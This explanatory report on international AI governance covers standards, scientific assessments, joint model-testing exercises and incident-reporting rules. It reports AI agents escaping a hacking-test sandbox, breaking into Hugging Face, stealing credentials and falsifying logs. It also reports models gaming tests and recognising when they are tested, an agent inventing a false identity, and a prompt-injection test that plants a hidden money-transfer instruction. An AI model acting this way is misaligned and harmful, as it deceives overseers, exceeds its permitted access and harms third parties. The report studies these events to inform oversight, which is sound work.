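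The EU has the most formal method of linking technical standards to law. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard that supports a particular law. If the Commission approves the standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes "harmonised". Regulators must then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, and ruled in 2024 that the public interest can require free access to them, even though standards bodies normally sell their documents.

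Trade law also gives international standards some influence. A World Trade Organization agreement requires governments to base technical regulations for products on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. This requirement probably does not apply to chatbots, since the agreement covers goods and a chatbot is usually an online service.

### What is missing for general-purpose models

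In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards supporting the AI Act by April 2025. They missed that date, and the first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment only in October 2025.

Standards for general-purpose models are further behind, because the 2023 request concerned high-risk systems. Developers rely instead on the Code of Practice, which can help them show compliance but doesn't create the same legal presumption as a harmonised standard.

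The delay comes from unsettled testing methods as well as slow committees. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would give a novice real help with a biological weapon, and a model's score on a hacking test can change with the tools and time testers give it. A standard that fixed today's tests might be out of date before the national bodies voted on it. One that described only a process would last longer, but regulators would learn less about the model from it.

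### Assessing risk before release, in four texts

The table shows what four international texts would call for if the American developer in the earlier example were about to release its image model.

| Text | Who must act | What should happen before release | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | Organisations that develop or run AI | Manage risk systematically in every phase of a system's life | Which risks, which tests, and when to stop |
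| Hiroshima code | Developers of advanced AI | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks, using both internal and independent testing | Which tests, and what result is good enough |
| Council of Europe treaty, Article 16 | The state | Have measures that require testing "where appropriate" | When testing is appropriate, who does it and how |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation that adopts the standard | Set criteria for risk, assess likelihood and consequences, and keep records | What the criteria are, and whether to release |

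The Hiroshima code sets out principles rather than law, yet it is more exact than the treaty about particular dangers, including weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. The treaty names no such capabilities, but it places a legal duty on the state and requires attention to the people whose rights a system may affect. Testing may also have to be repeated after a significant modification, which would matter if the Brazilian start-up retrained the model.

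The treaty's explanatory report describes the aim of Article 16 as a "uniform approach" to risk but leaves the method to each party. The Council of Europe argues that states are best placed to choose what suits their own circumstances. It has published a detailed assessment method, HUDERIA, but states do not have to use it. Two parties could therefore assess the same image model, reach opposite conclusions and both comply with the treaty.

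ISO/IEC 42001 has the most exact procedural requirements. Repeated risk assessments must produce consistent and comparable results, and must consider consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the organisation. An auditor can check whether the organisation met these requirements. But the organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a cautious company and a reckless one could both pass.

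None of the four texts sets a level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back. A standard can include a numerical threshold, and China's requires at least 90% of sampled answers to be free of listed risks. That threshold concerns prohibited content, which one government could decide on alone. States would have to agree on both the measurement and the limit before setting a similar threshold for weapons or hacking.

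### Does soft law harden or replace binding rules?

Supporters of voluntary agreements argue that such agreements become binding over time. Schwab and colleagues cite Hodes (2026), who expects "convergence through practice". Hodes expects voluntary promises to lead to shared assessments and standards, until the market expects compliance much as a regulator would.

The treaty takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD's 2023 definition, and the AI Act's definition is very close to it. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily promised to publish safety frameworks, and the following year California made them compulsory for large frontier developers. The treaty may likewise gain influence before many states join it. Hoxtell notes that the European Court of Human Rights could consult the treaty's explanatory report when deciding what the treaty covers.

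Critics respond that voluntary agreements let governments appear to act while avoiding binding rules. Their best evidence is the treaty, which lets a state meet a legal duty with voluntary measures. Schwab and colleagues also found that definitions of general-purpose AI are concentrated in non-binding guidance and strategies, while three-quarters of the binding instruments in their sample do not define it.

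The critics assume that governments would otherwise have passed stronger laws, which is hard to show. Japan had little interest in penalizing developers, with or without the Hiroshima code. States have been slow to ratify even a flexible treaty, which suggests that a stricter one would have attracted fewer of them. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI* similarly suggests that future negotiations at the United Nations may not produce a binding treaty.

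The argument that voluntary rules harden into law through practice also has a gap, because practice alone did not make safety frameworks law. California's legislature did, and it could because the developers were under its jurisdiction. Definitions and procedures have become binding most easily, as they cost companies relatively little. Outside checks and limits on risk have made much less progress, and California's legislators removed independent audits from SB 53 before passing it.

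Purchasing rules could also make part of the Hiroshima system binding. A health ministry could make a developer's answers part of the contract and require an independent auditor to check those about safety testing. A false answer would then be a breach of contract, even in a country with no AI law.

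## Shared scientific assessment and model testing

Governments can hardly set a common limit on dangerous capabilities while they disagree about what current models can do. Since 2023 they have tried to agree on the facts by asking scientists to assess the research and having government institutes test models together.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 asked for a regular scientific assessment of advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, with support from staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

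Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The countries listed include China but not the United States (Bengio, Clare and colleagues 2026), although many contributors work at American institutions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed drafts. The writers had the final say over the text, so a nominee's comments do not commit a government to the findings.

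By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. This slows the work and can soften the wording, but it makes it difficult for a government to later dispute a finding it has approved.

The 2026 edition of the AI report covers evidence published before December 2025. Its main findings include these:

- AI systems could answer expert-level science questions but still failed at some simpler tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture.
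- Several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.
- Criminals and groups linked to states were using AI in cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.
- Models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities.
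- AI had not affected overall employment, but demand for early-career workers showed signs of falling in some exposed occupations, such as writing.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm. Their report recommends no particular policy.

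An annual report also goes out of date quickly in this field. The February 2026 edition concluded that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to escape everyone's control. Within months, models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Those incidents fell well short of a permanent loss of control, but a government relying on the report would not have known about them.

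### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. The idea came from the 2024 negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, where many delegations had their first substantive discussions of AI governance, according to the United Nations Foundation (2026).

The UN Secretary-General proposed 40 members after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. No country may have more than two members, and both the United States and China have two. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel.

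The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments. Their mandate is to document what scientists know and where they disagree, without telling governments what to do. The mandate excludes military AI, so the panel cannot assess autonomous weapons, for example.

The panel released its first report on 1 July 2026, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). Much of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) concerns inequality between countries. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lacked the expertise to assess frontier models.

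The panel also explained why developers' test results are weak evidence. Developers design most of the safety tests themselves, and government experts mainly see the data that companies choose to share. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test, and many older tests have become so easy that they no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones. On regulation, the panel listed many existing rules and codes but found little evidence of how well they work.

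### Independence, membership and influence

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | Governments at the Bletchley Park summit | UN General Assembly |
| Who writes it | A team led by the chair | The 40 members |
| Governments' role | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members |
| Subject | Emerging risks from the most capable systems | Benefits, risks and wider effects of non-military AI |
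| How it reaches governments | International AI summits | The UN's Global Dialogue |

The UN panel has the stronger claim to address every country, because the General Assembly appointed its members and they come from every region. It also has a standing mandate, whereas the Safety Report depends on continued support from a few governments, particularly Britain's. But the Safety Report goes into more depth. Its 2026 edition dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, while the UN panel's much shorter report covered topics ranging from farming to child safety.

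The two bodies overlap a good deal. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who sit on the UN panel, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The UN report also cites the Safety Report. Agreement between them is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

Neither body can require a government to respond. A regulator in Kenya can use either report to question a developer's claims, but neither report includes a test of the model that a hospital there wants to buy.

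### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is meant to carry the panel's evidence into political discussion. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, list four initiatives that Secretary-General António Guterres announced there:

- a pledge on child safety;
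- a network to help countries develop AI skills and institutions;
- a Global Fund for AI;
- an initiative on AI's environmental effects.

These may help poorer countries if governments and companies pay for them. But the Secretary-General cannot bind states, and the meeting produced no treaty or common rule for developers. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, admitted that week that agreement among 193 member states is "almost impossible". *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) also quotes an official at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, who considered binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

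The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, after the panel's next annual report, according to Mila. Its main value so far is that countries with no AI industry can take part, since they have little say at meetings of the states that build or test frontier models.

### A network of testing institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

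The network's members agreed on a new mandate and confirmed the longer name in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The United Kingdom became the network's coordinator. It and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their institutes that year.

The network now concentrates on how to measure advanced AI. That probably makes it easier for the United States to remain a member, since governments can agree on how to run a hacking test without agreeing to regulate anyone. This focus also gives the network less reason to say which results are unacceptable.

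In July 2026, members met in Seoul as they completed their first joint guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers choosing suitable tests, making results comparable, and drawing out a model's best performance, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

China takes part in the scientific assessments, but it is not a member of the network and does not join its joint tests. It is promoting common testing through the ITU instead. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a standard for comparing the large models on which AI products rely. The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is leading work to turn the standard into an international testing system, Stokel-Walker reports. The network and the Chinese-led effort could therefore measure the same model in different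 ways, although the ITU gives Chinese and Western experts a place to compare methods.

### A joint test of AI agents

The network has published three joint exercises, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no later one. The third tested AI agents, which can use software tools to carry out a task, and involved all the members except the United States.

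Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The United Kingdom led a separate set of cybersecurity tests, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran them, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

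In Singapore's part, testers gave two models, a larger closed one ("Model A") and a smaller open-weight one ("Model B"), the same 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. In others, an innocent request led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to someone else, and the agent had to complete the request without obeying that instruction. A third group of tasks was vague or less obviously risky, such as a request to publish a list of posts, one of which contained a password.

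The institutes translated the tasks and about 1,000 simulated tools from English. Singapore then ran the agents and recorded each step. Two other AI models judged the recordings, and so did people from the institutes, who did not see the AI judges' marks.

Model A passed about 46% of the tasks on average (33% to 57% depending on the language), and Model B about 23% (14% to 35%). Only Model A did better in English than in other languages.

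These pass rates reflect both safety and competence. An agent could fail without causing harm, by refusing a harmless request or, in the vague tasks, by being unable to use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A more capable agent might therefore score better without being any less likely to commit fraud.

The better of the two AI judges disagreed with the human judges in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually too lenient. In one task, an agent had to transfer money from stolen accounts, and they classified the request as harmless. They disagreed with the human judges most in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, which are among the languages with the fewest other tests.

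Human annotators also disagreed with one another over questions such as whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Some forced such cases into "pass" or "fail", while others marked them as impossible to assess.

With only 156 tasks per language, a gap of two percentage points is about three tasks, so Seah and colleagues put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact figures. The results also come from a single run of each model in each language. The exercise was mainly a trial of the method, and it revealed faults that a single institute working in English could easily have missed.

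### Why results do not carry over easily

Suppose Britain's institute tested the American image model from the earlier example in March, and Kenya wanted to rely on the result in September. Kenya would first need to know what access the developer had given the British testers. They might have used a version without filters or examined the model's internal workings, while Kenyan officials could only send requests through the public service. A test with one kind of access may reveal a danger that a test with the other would miss.

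The prompts and tools also affect test results. In the agents exercise, the first instructions to the AI judges listed only ways to fail, and the judges marked some successful runs as failures. Whether a response is acceptable can also depend on national law. In the network's second exercise, which tested the models Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, Canadian testers found that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer worked as a test of copyright violations. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) explains that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. In Germany it lasts until the end of 2035, so the same response could be acceptable in Canada but not in Germany.

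Secrecy makes it harder to check another institute's work. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should explain their aims and methods but withhold details that could help people build weapons, hack computers or defeat safeguards. Publishing the questions would also let developers train on them. These are good reasons for secrecy, but without the details a foreign government cannot repeat the most important tests. Even in the agents exercise, the tested models were not named, so a hospital cannot tell whether the product it uses is the one that passed only 23% of the tasks.

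The model may also have changed by September if the developer updated it or the Brazilian start-up added its own filters or instructions. The Kenyan agency would then be using a different system from the one Britain tested, even if the name was the same. For this reason, the UN panel recommends monitoring systems after release, though it notes that developers have no common standard for studying usage without exposing users' private data.

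Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. One agent in the joint exercise created a false identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while advising that people use "such simulations" responsibly. More realistic imitation tools may reduce this problem, but when a model behaves well, testers cannot rule out that it has recognised the test.

### Accepting another country's tests

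Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test results instead of repeating the tests. OECD members have done this for chemicals since 1981. If a laboratory in one member country follows the agreed test methods and quality rules, the other members must accept its data. Each government still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical.

A similar arrangement for AI would save developers from repeating tests and give smaller countries evidence they could not afford to produce. But the chemicals system depends on settled methods and inspectors who check the laboratories. The AI network has only just written its first guidance and has no system for inspecting members' work or requiring others to accept that work. States could begin with narrow tests that change slowly, such as checking whether a service marks its images correctly, and leave tests for weapons or hacking until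 their methods are more stable.

Trust would also be easier if more members could run the tests themselves. Adan and colleagues found that in the three exercises, the leading institutes also ran the models. Kenya went from judging answers in Swahili to writing new fraud tasks, but no document shows it running a model. No document shows Canada running one either, so national wealth does not fully explain the difference. The records do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

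Adan and colleagues recommend giving each participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of the work. That would cost more and might produce less consistent results than leaving the tests to one experienced institute. But a country that has only judged the models' answers cannot repeat the test when the developer releases a new version.

### Who must act on a bad result?

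No government seems to be legally required to act when a model fails one of these tests. Britain's institute can only warn the developer and ministers. The EU's AI Office is the only evaluator in the study by Schwab and colleagues with power to act on its findings, but it can choose how to respond because the law does not tie any particular score to an order or a withdrawal. The American order against Anthropic's models in June used export law and did not depend on any agreed test.

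Developers may have firmer duties than governments. Under EU law, developers' duty to reduce systemic risk would make it hard for them to justify ignoring a serious warning from a foreign institute. In California, a large developer's published safety framework might require it to respond to such a warning. A British test could therefore have more legal effect in the EU or California than in the UK, if the British institute shared its findings and EU or Californian officials chose to use them.

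## Reporting serious incidents at home and across borders

A safety test can cause an incident. In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. For about a week, neither company knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it did not intend to release, could find and exploit software flaws. The company had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet.

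According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on these models were looking for the answers to the test and reached the internet on 8 July through a previously unknown flaw in software they were allowed to use. Between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters account that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

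Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week and informed law enforcement before making it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know which model had powered it. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests, so they ran an open-weight Chinese model on their own machines.

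OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network. A day later, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies were evidently investigating the same event. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July.

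OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the hacking test, but they let it continue. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. They took the server offline and told the software's maker about the flaw, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of the messages between agents. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents got out again the next day. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

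### Did OpenAI have to tell the authorities?

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act counts an event as serious if it leads to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights;
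- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, adds deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, so OpenAI would have had until 25 July.

It is less certain whether the duty applied at all. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it offers the public. But the agents might have breached data-protection rights if they obtained personal information, or done serious harm to property if the cost of rebuilding the systems counts as such harm. OpenAI could argue that the Act excludes models still in research, though this argument is stronger for the prototype than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

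The AI Office can ask about an event even if it does not meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. It did so in November, when it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents, but both companies had already published accounts of their incidents. A regulator that relies on such questions may learn of an incident no sooner than the public.

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains. Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident depends on harm that has already happened, such as an injury caused by stolen model weights.

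The exception concerns a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so falsifying logs could well qualify. But OpenAI could dispute that the risk of catastrophe rose materially, and outsiders cannot easily check whether either model passed the law's threshold of 10^26 training operations. If the duty applied, the report would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after the public announcement.

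New York's RAISE Act will use the same definition from January 2027 but shorten the deadline to 72 hours.

### Laws that depend on the victim

In most countries, cybersecurity or privacy law requires the organisation that suffered such an intrusion to report it. China's national rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give ordinary network operators at most four hours to inform the provincial internet regulator. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. The rules apply to incidents above a certain size, such as a leak of at least a million people's personal information or a direct loss of at least 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The losses from a similar intrusion at a Chinese counterpart of Hugging Face might have reached the financial threshold.

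Australia's Privacy Act gives organisations up to 30 days to assess a suspected data breach. If the breach is likely to cause anyone serious harm, they must then notify the privacy regulator and the people affected as soon as practicable. The law became more relevant when Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, which VOA also reports. The Act covers federal agencies, while states have their own rules for theirs. In either case, the body holding the health data would have the main duty. If that body failed to notice the intrusion, a developer abroad could know about it without having a clear duty under the Act to warn Australia.

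| Law | Who reports, and what triggers the duty | Deadline | Recipient | Duty to tell other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Developer of a model with systemic risk, after a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None outside the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer, after a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services, or another appropriate authority in urgent cases | None |
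| China's cybersecurity rules | Network operator, after an incident above a set size | Usually 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Provincial internet regulator, or the sector's regulator and police | None |
| Australia's Privacy Act | Organisation holding personal data, after a breach likely to cause serious harm | Up to 30 days to assess, then as soon as practicable | Privacy regulator and affected people | None |

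California may pass reports to the US federal government, but SB 53 does not mention foreign governments. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Brazilian company, none of these four laws would have required a government that knew about the break-in to tell Brazil.

Few incident-reporting duties are written specifically for AI. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found that, as of May 2026, only the EU and California required reports of AI incidents. In the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, reporting duties mostly use channels set up under other fields of law, so they tend to cover companies that apply AI rather than those that build the models.

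### Near misses and harms that add up

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined whether such rules catch the incidents they are meant to. They designed eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases, including a cyber-espionage campaign, the Grok images and an alleged poison plot. By these criteria, five cases needed international coordination and two needed a warning. The criteria excluded the other three, one because AI's role was unconfirmed.

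The EU and California focus on different kinds of harm. Schwab and colleagues, summarising a comparison by Gomez and colleagues, note that California's "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct counterparts in EU law. (Schwab worked on both studies, so they are not independent.) A model that unlawfully rejected thousands of job applicants could infringe fundamental rights in the EU without causing a critical safety incident in California. If a model deceived its developer without harming anyone, the incident might be reportable only in California. A regulator that relied on the other's reports would therefore miss some of the events its own law covers.

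Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires developers to report near misses. In the Hugging Face case, if OpenAI had been required to report the alert of 27 June within five days, a regulator would have known about it by 2 July, nine days before the main intrusion began. Officials might not have understood the danger in time, but the duty could have brought the alert to the attention of senior managers, who could have stopped the tests themselves.

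A duty to report every unusual event would overwhelm the AI Office's small safety team. Schwab and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real systems or people in ten of its own test runs. A short list of automatic triggers would be more practical. International health rules, for example, require states to report even a single case of smallpox. For AI, the list could include an agent escaping a sealed test environment or taking control of its developer's systems.

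Neither the EU nor California has a working method for adding up linked incidents. If criminals used one model in 30 separate attacks that each seriously injured two people, the total of 60 would exceed California's threshold of 50 for a catastrophic risk, but the law counts each incident's casualties separately. There is a precedent in the EU, where banks and other financial firms already have to combine computer failures that share a cause.

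Some harms show up as a higher rate of a problem among users rather than as separate incidents. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of its weekly ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. They propose setting a normal level for such measures and requiring a report when the rate rises abnormally. If the number of users stayed the same, a rise to 0.1% would add more than 200,000 people. Regulators would first have to agree on what to measure, because developers now use different categories. They would also have to set the normal level themselves, or a company could present a high rate of harm as ordinary.

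The study's main weakness is that the same researchers devised the criteria, chose the ten cases and judged them. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide some cases differently. But anyone can check their main observations about near misses and linked incidents against the text of the laws.

### The OECD's common format

In February 2025, the OECD published a common format for reporting AI incidents. Its 29 questions, seven of them mandatory, cover topics such as the harm and its severity, who was affected, the industry and what the AI system was doing. The format's definition of an incident resembles the EU's list of serious harms but also covers less severe ones. The OECD separately defines a "hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which gives governments a category for near misses.

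If Australia, Brazil and the EU all used the format, they could compare incidents and see whether the same kind of system was failing in each place. The AI Incident Database, which independently collects public reports, listed 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to figures cited by Schwab and colleagues. Part of the increase may reflect more press attention.

The format is voluntary and has no deadlines, so it could complement the duties in EU and Californian law but not replace them. It would also have been of limited use in the first days after the Hugging Face intrusion, because on 16 July Hugging Face could have described the harm but would have had to leave the model's name blank. The two companies connected their cases through matching credentials and a server name. Security teams usually exchange such technical evidence in confidence, so governments would need a fast,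 private channel for it as well as a common form for later analysis.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

During President Xi's state visit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. The two official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost the same. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel", for "SI incidents" in the White House text and "AI incidents" in the text from China's State Council. SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's term for AI. The White House promised another meeting "by" November, and the State Council promised one "in" November. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds nothing about how the channel would work.

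The China-US AI dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the dialogue and held a first session before the summit, according to China's Ministry of Commerce in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This arrangement puts the dialogue under senior officials who already meet, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt it.

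American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings criticises the mismatch between the delegations, as the United States sent mainly technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of US administration.

The September texts leave three important matters open, including what counts as an incident. Before the summit, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) reported, Bessent spoke of alerts about events that threaten national security. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that by 10 November he was describing a direct channel for "serious incidents". Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, thinks an agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely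 trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face intrusion would clearly meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's.

The governments also have not named the people who would send and receive alerts. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify what should happen after an alert, either. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that both countries' leaders should quickly learn of an incident affecting nuclear command systems. A less serious incident would need technical staff who could identify the model and help stop it.

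The largest gap is that companies have no clear way to get incident reports to the channel. Triolo points out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no general federal rule requiring this of AI developers, although President Trump's AI task force is reviewing how the government learns of such incidents. China's rapid reporting rules are designed mainly for organisations that suffer an incident, not for developers whose agents cause one elsewhere.

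If OpenAI's agents had broken into a model-sharing site in Hangzhou, the site might have told Chinese officials within hours that servers connected to an American company were attacking it. In the actual incident, OpenAI did not identify its role until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. OpenAI might then have reported to California. California could have informed Washington, which would have had to decide whether to alert Beijing. Meanwhile, Chinese officials would have had to guess whether the attack was deliberate.

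Chinese experts worry about this kind of mistake. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, warns that governments that distrust each other could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as intentional escalation. A Chinese scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina makes a similar point about malfunctioning AI systems, and recommends joint exercises and agreed terms as well as a channel.

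The channel could help even before anyone knew the cause. Beijing could have asked whether an American company was running the agents, and Washington could have asked the few developers capable of running them. This would work only if each government believed the other's answer, particularly a denial.

### Did the November meeting take place?

United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that China and the United States had confirmed a meeting for 27 November, and a Caixin article on 24 November still described it as due that month. By 5 December, neither government appeared to have announced that the meeting had taken place or that they had agreed on triggers or contacts.

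Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The more general Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Neither statement settles how the incident channel would work.

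### What a warning can give away

An early warning can limit the damage to other victims. OpenAI's agents had also used an account on another company's service and taken over an application belonging to a cloud company's customer. A warning lets such organisations change their credentials and check for stolen data before anyone can fully explain the incident.

But a warning can expose a flaw before it is fixed. In July, OpenAI reported the first flaw privately to the software's maker so that the maker could prepare a fix. Sending the same details to several governments would increase the chance of a leak, and a rival government might use the flaw for spying. An alert about an unusually capable model could also reveal to a competitor how far its developer had advanced. Triolo thinks the US-China channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

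Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety. His company's business depends on open sharing, but this case partly supports him because each company had information the other needed. The case is a stronger argument for promptly informing those affected than for immediately publishing every technical detail.

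Companies may also hesitate because a report can become evidence against them. Hugging Face had complained to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was involved. Delangue later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint. A hospital that had lost patients' records might be less forgiving. Gomez and colleagues say that developers can see most dangers first but have the least incentive to report them, which is a strong argument against letting them decide whether to report.

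Aviation offers a possible compromise. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA's confidential reporting scheme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI law could similarly protect companies that promptly report near misses, while still letting victims sue over actual harm. The protection would need to exclude companies that ignored repeated warnings, because they could otherwise use reporting as an easy way to avoid responsibility.

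A first alert could also leave out the most sensitive information, such as the method of attack and the model's test scores. It could give the time of the incident, the services affected, the credentials to replace and a person to contact. Hugging Face and OpenAI needed little more than that to connect their investigations on 20 July.

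## Proposals for a global AI safety body

No international organisation can inspect an AI developer or order it to hold back a model. In September 2026, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an institution to set standards and help verify them. Canada wants a board that would test models before release. China has founded its own organisation, though it focuses mainly on access to AI. These efforts followed a series of summits that produced mostly voluntary promises.

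### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The declaration from the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The United States and China signed it, along with 26 other countries and the EU.

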